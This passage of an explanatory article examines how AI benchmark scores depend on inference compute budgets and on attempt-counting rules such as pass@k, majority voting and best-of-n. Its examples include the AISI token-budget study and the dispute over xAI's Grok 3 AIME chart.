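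The curves may also cross, in which case neither model is better at every budget. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* reproduces a METR chart in which o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three have small token budgets. The part of the chart most relevant to a buyer is the part nearest to what they expect to spend.

The right-hand end of a curve needs the most caution because expensive runs are more likely to fail or go missing. In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the public version of o3, a different model from the preview. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Plotting 82% would have made the curve look very steep, but the answered puzzles tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the result off its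 leaderboard. Counting every missing answer as wrong would have given about 30%, which might have made extra effort look harmful.

ARC Prize now draws a line connecting each model's results at different levels of reasoning. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. The leaderboard leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, which keeps very expensive runs from dominating the chart, but readers can't see what a model would do with a larger budget.

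### When a log-x chart is fair

A logarithmic axis is often the right choice. On a linear axis 15 centimetres wide that runs to $4,560, the $26 run of o3 would sit less than a millimetre from the left edge, and the cheaper models would be on top of one another. Ord accepted that charts sometimes need a logarithmic axis when the score responds very little to cost. The axis does little harm if it is numbered and the models' cost ranges overlap.

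A logarithmic cost axis can also make progress look smaller than it is. A model that costs a tenth as much as its predecessor moves only one step to the left, and readers tend to look at the highest point on the chart. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini than by the o3 preview's record score. o3-mini, a small model, used a thousandth as much computing as the preview and clearly beat the existing trend.

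Spending that adds only a few percentage points to a benchmark score may still be good value. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query might be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. OpenAI has made a related case by showing that its revenue rose in step with its computing. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replied that the causation probably ran the other way, with growing revenue paying for more computing. He may be right, but that doesn't undermine the argument for the $100,000 query, because a benchmark score doesn't measure what a solved problem is worth.

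A more serious challenge to Ord is about what the cost axis should measure. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the cost per task can rise for two reasons. A model may need more compute for the same task, or it may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Redwood proposes replacing dollars on the horizontal axis with the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge.

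Suppose a programmer charges $120 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $3, which is 2.5% of the human cost. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $24, the cost is eight times higher but still 2.5% of what the programmer would charge. On Redwood's axis, the new model is directly above the old one. If the successor instead needs $30 for the one-hour task, it moves to 25%, and further increases of that kind will soon make it more expensive than the programmer.

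Redwood's post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most progress in 2025 probably came from models doing bigger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, but its charts use invented data. Ord had reached a gloomier view from METR's real cost curves. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord estimated that o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer, although he warned that the prices METR had used for OpenAI's models might be too high. In the comments on the Redwood post, its author objected that METR had drawn the curves by cutting models off early. A model that saves its answer until the end of a large budget would look useless on a small one, even if it could have done the task cheaply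 when told to.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from...*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested Redwood's idea on data from METR's individual runs. For tasks near each model's time horizon, successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share showed no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Limiting spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months. The analysis also found a flaw in Ord's method. He divided the budget a model needed to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon, but much of that budget was spent on tasks far longer than the horizon. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a cost of more than $10.

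The 3% figure is probably too low for a typical job, since models tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them, and the analysis had to estimate prices from token counts. The lack of a trend is better supported, because it remained when the analysis included failed runs. For METR's software tasks, Redwood's explanation fits the evidence better than Ord's.

On ARC-AGI-1 the distinction supports Ord's argument. The puzzles stayed the same size and people solved them for about $5 each throughout, so all of the extra spending on o3 raised its cost relative to a person's. The high-compute run cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times as much as a human.

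That cost soon fell. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* cited OpenAI's figure that this cost roughly 1/390 as much as the o3 preview. That is about $12 per puzzle, still above the human price but far closer to it than Ord had expected after one year.

The ratio of 390 also needs careful interpretation because it compares GPT-5.2 Pro with o3's run of 1,024 attempts, which is on the flat part of o3's curve, where much more spending added very few points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about half as much as o3's six-attempt run and scored 15 points more.

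## Finding out how much computing each answer took

Most benchmark scores appear in tables, without an axis showing how much computing the answers took. That figure may be in a footnote or deep in a technical report, but often nobody has published it.

### Where to look

The effort setting is usually the easiest to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, notes under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Two rows of the same table may therefore come from different settings, and the tables don't show which setting produced each score.

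Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for all five settings on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number.

| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
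| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Moving from low to medium adds 9 points and uses 1.8 times as many tokens, while moving from high to max adds 2 points, uses 2.1 times as many tokens, and takes 2.4 times as long.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an even wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its highest setting, max, used 11 times as many tokens as its lowest and raised its score from 58 to 66 on an earlier version of the index. Moving from the second-highest setting to max raised the score by only one point, from 65 to 66, but increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

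Besides the effort setting, the computing used depends on how many tokens, minutes or actions the tester allowed per task. A token limit can count only what the model writes or also everything it reads, and the two counts can differ fiftyfold for an agent that works over many steps.

It also helps to check whether a result came from parallel runs. In late 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had outperformed everyone who had ever taken a two-hour engineering exam the company gives to job candidates. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* notes that the model used "parallel test-time compute", meaning that several attempts ran at once. A customer who sends the model one request gets only one attempt.

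Tools can add computing that token counts don't include. On PostTrainBench, where AI agents train a smaller model, each agent can use a powerful graphics processor for ten hours. The token count covers only what the agent reads and writes.

### When the figures are missing

Developers and testers often don't report how much computing each answer took. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found no token budget in 42 of the 61 sources they checked for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. A reader can still often work out upper or lower limits on the computing used.

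Dividing the cost per task by the price per output token gives an upper limit on how many tokens the model wrote. Artificial Analysis paid $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra at max effort, and OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, so the model wrote at most about 125,000 tokens per task on average. The true figure is lower because part of the $6.24 was for input.

Elapsed time gives a similar bound. A model that writes 50 tokens a second for 20 minutes produces 60,000 tokens. If a developer reports a much higher count for a 20-minute run at that speed, several copies of the model must have been working at once.

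The length of a benchmark's tasks indicates how many tokens a model needed. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), identified the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled human would take. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures are rough, and they rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, under which a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens. But if a benchmark of hour-long tasks has a limit of 20,000 tokens, its low scores probably reflect the limit more than the models' abilities.

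When none of this is possible, the best guess is that a developer tested its own new model at or near the highest setting. OpenAI's note and Anthropic's practice both support this guess. It is much less reliable for the rival models in the same table, and for results from outside testers, who pay for their own tokens.

### Tokens, dollars and minutes

Token counts are an imperfect measure of computing, even though they don't depend on prices or on how busy the servers are. A token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and companies divide text into tokens differently. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on three models in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 used the fewest tokens but cost the most to test. It used 48 million tokens and cost $1,498, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million and cost $1,201.

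Rereading also inflates token counts for agents. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and at each step it reads everything it has written so far and writes another 1,000 tokens. It writes 100,000 tokens and reads 4.95 million. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, with the 90% discount for text the system has already processed, the reading and the writing each cost about $5. A report could truthfully give the token count for this run as 100,000 or about 5 million.

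Buyers care about cost in dollars, but prices can change when the amount of computing doesn't. Anthropic cut its price for rereading stored text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which Artificial Analysis estimated had lowered the cost of Fable 5.1 from about $5.16 to $3.76 per task. Its successor costs $40 per million output tokens instead of $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices also reflect a profit margin or subsidy that outsiders can't see.

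Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't show how much work was done in parallel. Ten copies of a model running for 20 minutes can use ten times as much computing as one copy running for the same time. Elapsed time also depends on what the user pays. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that can produce the same answer in as little as half the time for twice the price.

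OpenAI used minutes per task in one of its main comparisons. In simulations on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That is a real gain for anyone who cares about speed, but the times are a poor guide to cost because Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's price per token at 2.5 times Sol's.

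No measure of computing is reliable from a single run. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, found that a model could use very different numbers of tokens when asked the same question several times, even when every answer was right. It also found two models that scored within 3 points of each other on a mathematics competition, though one used at least five times as many tokens as the other.

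### What larger budgets add

For years a low limit hardly mattered, because most models stopped making progress early. AISI noticed a change in cybersecurity from November 2025, when new models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI then tested how far the same was true in other areas and published the results in June 2026.

The study ran six models, three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. The study added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only a model in both sets could have taken all seven. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which the study describes as one to three orders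 of magnitude above the usual defaults. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged three in a row to be the same.

The table shows how many points the models gained, on average, between the largest budget testers typically allow and the largest in the study.

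| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
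| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The paper doesn't define its ± figures, which look alarmingly big beside the two large gains. They appear to be standard deviations across the 12 combinations of model and test condition, because treating the figures for each condition that way and combining them reproduces the overall figures almost exactly. If so, they show that some models gained far more than others. The chance error in the average would be smaller, roughly 4 points for Humanity's Last Exam with six models.

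The FrontierMath result is less certain than that calculation suggests. The study used only the 12 public problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain amounts to 1.4 problems. Every model was tested on the same 12, and extra runs can't make up for having so few problems. The problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks need a different caution, because some testers already allow large budgets there and the study measured from the top of the usual range. Its largest budget was only 1.4 times the typical maximum for TerminalBench and less than double for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI describes a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be right, because a tester who stops at 1 million tokens misses a lot, while one who stops at 16 million misses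 very little.

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out, by the study's generous definition. A curve counts as still rising if it climbs at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, so two late successes in 430 runs are enough. But the HealthBench curves had all flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens, so testers lose almost nothing by stopping there.

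Newer models mostly did better at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks where the study could measure this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the later models' scores generally kept rising. A low budget can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make the improvement look too small.

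### Second tries and feedback

Part of the gain came from letting models answer again. In half the runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it was told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). The table shows how much the share of successful runs rose from the first submission to the best level reached.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average |
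| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told they were wrong kept trying new answers, and they took 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain, compared with three on FrontierMath.

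Telling a model whether its answer is right is realistic for programming, where the model can often run tests, and for formal proofs, which software can check. Feedback produces the largest gain on exam questions in subjects like chemistry or history, but it is much less realistic there, because a user who already knew the answer wouldn't need to ask.

Even the gains without feedback are higher than most users would see, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, while a user who receives four different answers has to choose one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

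A report that gives only the total number of tokens doesn't show whether they went to one long run or several short ones. Splitting the largest budget among ten runs, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose by less than 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse than they had with one long run.

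### Noam Brown's case for curves

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who worked on its first reasoning models, thinks the industry should stop publishing single scores. In an interview with No Priors, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (June 2026), he described the launch of GPT-5.5. The benchmark table showed it only a few points ahead of GPT-5.4, and people doubted that it was much better until they had used it for a few hours. Brown attributed the small gap to GPT-5.4's much longer thinking time at its maximum setting. With equal thinking time, he said, GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

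In that case, unequal amounts of computing made progress look too small. They can also make it look too large, as when a company runs a model five times, has a judge pick the best answer and publishes the result as if it came from a better model. Brown worried about this too, and proposed that testers either set a budget in tokens, dollars or time, or plot the score against the computing used.

He rejected the alternative of letting every model run until it stops improving. That worked for GPT-3, which couldn't do much more with $10 million than with $10. But he said recent models with a suitable harness can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, and by then the next model may be out.

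Brown's example favours his employer's newer model, and OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, three months later, still gave one score per benchmark. AISI, which has no model to sell, has results that support him. For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI thinks one simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

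For safety tests, an error of that size could be serious. AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, but Brown pointed out that most don't specify how much a tester should spend before concluding that the model can't. A test with a $10 limit provides little evidence of what an attacker could do with $10,000. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that these policies should take account of realistic high-compute use.

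For everyday use, the low-compute end of the curve may matter more. Brown said that waiting a week for an answer isn't practical and that people work best with a model when they can go back and forth quickly.

### What a curve costs

The main objection to Brown's proposal is the expense. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of $60 per run for some of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Five runs on each of 71 tasks could therefore cost up to $21,300 for a single model, which academics often can't afford.

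In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr gives examples of benchmark makers spending little on running agents. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but the agents spend at most a few dollars. On PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The researcher doesn't blame the benchmark makers, who have to choose what to spend money on, and offers only a guess at how much scores would rise with more spending.

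The expense is a good reason to avoid very large budgets, but a weaker reason to leave out curves. A tester who runs a model for 10 million tokens can record when it first got the right answer, and then work out what the score would have been at 1 million or 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way, at no extra running cost. Testing each effort setting separately costs more, but not enormously more. All five of GPT-6 Astra's settings used 141 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, 2.6 times as many as the max setting alone.

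The cheap method is open to the same objection as METR's cost curves, which is that a model cut off early might have answered sooner if told its budget. In a July 2026 note on measures of AI ability, METR says that testers should ideally tell the model its budget, but that it is unclear how large the effect is.

Testers might also stop early and estimate the rest of the curve. Brown suggested this but noted that there had been little research on it, and AISI is working on methods. Where a curve will level off can be hard to predict. METR's researchers expected scores on their own machine-learning tasks to level off as the models made more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

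### Turning a curve into a number

People will still want a single number for a table, but if that number measures only accuracy, whoever spends the most can rank first. Kapoor and colleagues made an early case for controlling for cost in *AI Agents That Matter*, first released in 2024. In a passage that METR quotes, they pointed out that an agent can often score higher just by trying again. The score of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

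METR's note lists several measures that account for spending but doesn't recommend any single one for every purpose. An invented example with two models shows how three of them work.

| Spending per task | Old model's score | New model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $4 | 50% | 60% |
| $16 | 60% | 80% |

The most common measure is a matched-cost comparison, which compares scores at the same spending. At $1 the new model is 10 points behind the old one, at $4 it is 10 points ahead, and at $16 it is 20 points ahead. A company that compared its new model's $16 score with the old model's $1 score would show a gain of 40 points, which doesn't exist at any single price. A tester who allowed only $1 would conclude that the new model was worse.

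McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, but the price of a token can differ between models. Claude Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as its predecessor, so a buyer with a fixed budget could have given it three times as many. The study probably understates the improvement for that buyer.

METR's second measure instead compares how much each model must spend to reach a given score. To reach 60%, the old model needs $16 and the new one $4, a saving of three quarters. The old model never reached 80% within the budgets tested, so the saving at that score can't be calculated, and this measure can't show the gain from a higher plateau.

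Artificial Analysis made such a comparison when it reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. The saving is meaningful only if the scores are equal. OpenAI's launch post put Astra 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of the same index, so the tie may depend on the version or the settings. Scores don't need to be matched when the better model also costs less. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 at high effort did better than the older Fable 5 on a test of office work and cost $10.41 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5.

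The third measure is the cost per correct answer:

cost per correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds on 40% of attempts needs 2.5 attempts on average to get one success, so at $1 per attempt a correct answer costs $2.50. In the example, that is the lowest cost per correct answer for either model at any budget. The new model's lowest is $3.33, at $1 per attempt, and its cost rises to $6.67 at $4 per attempt.

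The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worth repeating. It works for one problem at a time, but can greatly understate the cost when applied to the average score of a whole benchmark. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10%. Correct answers cost $1.11 and $10, or $5.56 on average, but dividing $1 by the average success rate of 50% gives $2. If the model never solves one of the problems, the true cost of solving them all is infinite.

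The formula also leaves out the cost of checking answers. METR recommends counting every cost, and someone often has to read each answer to find out whether it is right. If that takes $10 of a person's time per answer, the new model at $4 per attempt becomes cheaper per correct answer than the old model at $1 per attempt. A correct answer costs $23.33 (14 ÷ 0.6) with the new model and $27.50 (11 ÷ 0.4) with the old one.

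## Finding out how many attempts a score allowed

A cost per correct answer is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are correct. Being able to tell also matters for benchmark scores when a model gets several tries at each task. Testers can turn repeated tries into a score in at least five ways, and the same model can get 34% under one and nearly 100% under another.

### Five ways to count attempts

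Pass@1 scores a model on a single attempt, which resembles ordinary use, where someone asks once and acts on the answer. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on newly released mathematics competitions and has each model answer every question four times. A model that gets a question right three times out of four earns three quarters of a point, so the extra runs reduce the effect of luck without giving the model extra chances.

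Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. It suits people who can recognise a correct answer and lose little from wrong ones, such as a programmer with thorough tests or a hacker who can keep trying to break in.

Best-of-n means making n attempts and using a selector to choose which one to submit. The selector can be a person, a set of tests or a second model trained to score answers. The score depends on the selector as well as the model. A company uses best-of-n when it generates several drafts and shows its customers only the best one.

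In a majority vote, which charts often label cons@k, a model answers the same question k times and submits its most frequent answer. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

The strictest rule, all-k-correct, counts a task as solved only if every one of k attempts is right. It suits jobs that a model does repeatedly without supervision, such as handling refund requests, where getting one request right doesn't make up for getting another wrong. Researchers often write it as pass^k, which is easy to misread as pass@k.

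### The formula for pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@4 is to make four attempts at each task and see whether any of them succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a steadier method, which they credit to a 2021 paper on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues. The tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are right. Then:

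pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the tester's n recorded attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k attempts drawn at random are all wrong. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is right. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

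Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and the tester wants pass@4. Of the 210 possible sets of four attempts, 70 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. If fewer than four attempts were wrong, every set of four would include a right answer, and the estimate would be 100%.

Treating the observed success rate, c/n, as the true one and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives results that are too low on average. If a model solves a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. A tester who makes two attempts to estimate it will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. This calculation gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, which average 62.5%, while the correct formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

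All-k-correct has a matching formula, C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k). A model that gets 8 of 10 attempts right has a pass@1 of 80% and a pass@4 of 100%, but the chance that four attempts drawn from the ten are all right is 33%.

### One model and ten tasks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. A model solves each of five tasks on 90% of its attempts. It solves each of three others on 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers to those vary so much that none is common. On each of the last two, it is right 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The table shows how many tasks it solves on average under four rules.

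| Tasks | Pass@1 | Majority of 64 | Pass@64 | Four out of four right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five solved 90% of the time | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.28 |
| Three solved 40% of the time | 1.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Two solved 20% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Score | 61% | About 80% | Nearly 100% | 34% |

On the three middle tasks, the right answer gets about 26 of the 64 votes and wins easily, because the other 38 are split among many wrong answers. On the last two, the right answer gets about 13 votes and the most common wrong answer gets about 38. Voting turns a 20% chance of success into almost none, and more votes would make failure more certain. The most common wrong answer doesn't affect pass@64, since the chance that all 64 attempts at such a task fail is less than one in a million.

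The model's best-of-64 score depends on the selector. It would be 61% if the selector picked at random and nearly 100% if it always picked a correct answer when there was one. A selector that favors confident wrong answers could lower the score below 61%.

Readers can't work out the other scores from the 61% alone. If the model had a 61% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@4 would be 98% and its score for solving a task on all four attempts would be 14%. In the example, these scores are 88% and 34%. A model that always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest would score 61% under every rule.

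OpenAI's o1 scores show a similar spread on a real exam. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. The last method is a form of best-of-n.

Voting helped o1 much less on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where it raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions, it lowered the score from 69.2% to 68.4%. This is probably partly because a GPQA question has only four options, so a model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer than on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

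### The Grok 3 dispute

xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the reasoning version scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means a majority vote over 64 attempts. The chart shows the gain from the extra attempts as a lighter area on Grok's bars. The bars for OpenAI's o3-mini-high (o3-mini at its high effort setting) have no such area.

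An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing its own majority-vote scores with a single-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

| Model | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not shown |

Both Grok models scored higher than o3-mini-high at the full height of the bars, which included voting. On a single attempt, both scored lower than o3-mini-high, Grok 3 by 9.3 points. Voting also reversed the order of the two Grok models, as the smaller one scored higher than the larger on a single attempt but lower with voting.

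Other sources support most of these figures. xAI's text confirms the 93.3% and the voting method but doesn't mention the 77.3%, which Data Phoenix attributes to xAI's chart. *MathArena* independently tested Grok 3 mini at high effort and reported an average of 81.7% over four runs, almost exactly xAI's own figure, though it may have tested a later version of the model. According to Data Phoenix, the 86.6% for o3-mini-high also came from MathArena. The main table in MathArena's May 2025 paper omits o3-mini because o4-mini had replaced it, but the figure fits the project's method of four runs on 30 problems, since 104 correct answers out of 120 would be 86.7%.

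Arithmetic can often reveal how a tester counted attempts on a small benchmark. With 30 problems, a single run or a single round of voting can only give multiples of 3.3%. A score of 93.3% is 28 problems, but 77.3% would be 23.2, so it must be an average over several runs. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% would be 27.2, which a single round of voting can't produce. Four rounds with 109 right answers out of 120 would fit, but xAI doesn't explain the figure in its text. This method doesn't work when tasks earn partial credit, and a whole number of tasks doesn't prove that the model had only one try.

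xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company had copied OpenAI's way of presenting results. That was partly true. OpenAI's chart for o1 in September 2024 had solid bars for one attempt and shaded areas for a majority of 64. But OpenAI had published both scores for every model it compared on AIME. GPT-4o, the weakest, went from 9.3% to 13.4% with voting, and o1 from 74.4% to 83.3%.

Data Phoenix describes a closer match to xAI's chart, an OpenAI comparison in which o3-mini-high, with one attempt, beat the older o1, whose answers were chosen by majority vote over 64 attempts. An unequal comparison can be good evidence when the winner is the one at a disadvantage, but in xAI's chart the winner had the extra attempts.

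The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, called the charts "more or less cheating", but said xAI wasn't lying. That seems fair for the AIME result, because the announcement named the method, but the announcement's next sentence gives Grok 3's scores on GPQA and a coding benchmark without saying how many attempts they took. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, asked what the shaded regions showed and noted that readers didn't know the inference cost of any model in the chart. A news summary, *Grok 3 Scales Up*, reported that the Grok models had outperformed o3-mini, using "a large but unspecified amount of computation".

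The dispute didn't settle which model would do better if both had the larger number of attempts. Voting might have raised o3-mini-high's score too. It needed only two more problems to match Grok 3's 28, and voting had raised o1's score on the previous year's exam by the equivalent of nearly three problems. For someone who pressed Grok's "Think" button once, though, 77.3% was the more relevant score.

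xAI's results for its next model, Grok 4, were easier to interpret. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the model scored 25.4% on that benchmark by itself, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% in a version called Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several AI agents at once. The two closest rivals scored 26.9% and 24.9% with tools. The like-for-like lead was therefore 11.7 points, compared with 17.5 for someone who used the Heavy score. This time xAI's model was ahead either way.

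### When many attempts are legitimate

Extra attempts are a fair way to get a better result when someone can easily check the answers. A mathematician who wants one valid proof and can run a proof checker such as Lean has no reason to care how many attempts failed, apart from the cost of running them. For such work, pass@1 understates what a model can do.

Software tests are the other common way to check attempts. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, up to 250 attempts at each of the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when a report counted as solved if any of 250 attempts succeeded. The best system at the time had solved 43% with one attempt each.

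Comparing 250 attempts with one has the same weakness as xAI's chart, but the researchers also compared costs. With the same harness, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Anyone with a reliable test for each bug would therefore have solved more bugs for less money with the five DeepSeek attempts. That is a big condition, because the tests were the ones the benchmark uses for grading, and a programmer facing a new bug often has to write the test first.

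A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also inflates a score more as the number of attempts grows. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a model that never solves a task would pass 1% of the time with one attempt and 92% of the time with 250 (1 − 0.99^250). Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, and some incorrect programs passed by chance. Removing those problems left the results much the same, so the gain to 56% doesn't seem to depend on the inconsistent tests.

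Checkers can reject correct answers too. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset listed as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of those solutions failed. With such tests, a model may need many attempts to write a correct program that also produces the one output the tests accept.

Guessing is another reason to distrust pass@k when answers are short. A model that guesses at random among four options will score 25% at pass@1 and 68% at pass@4. In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments, a tiny model, Pythia-160M, scored 0.27% at pass@1 and 57% at pass@10,000 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Lucky guesses may account for much of the 57%. The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found it sound in over 90% of cases,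 but those answers were to grade-school problems.

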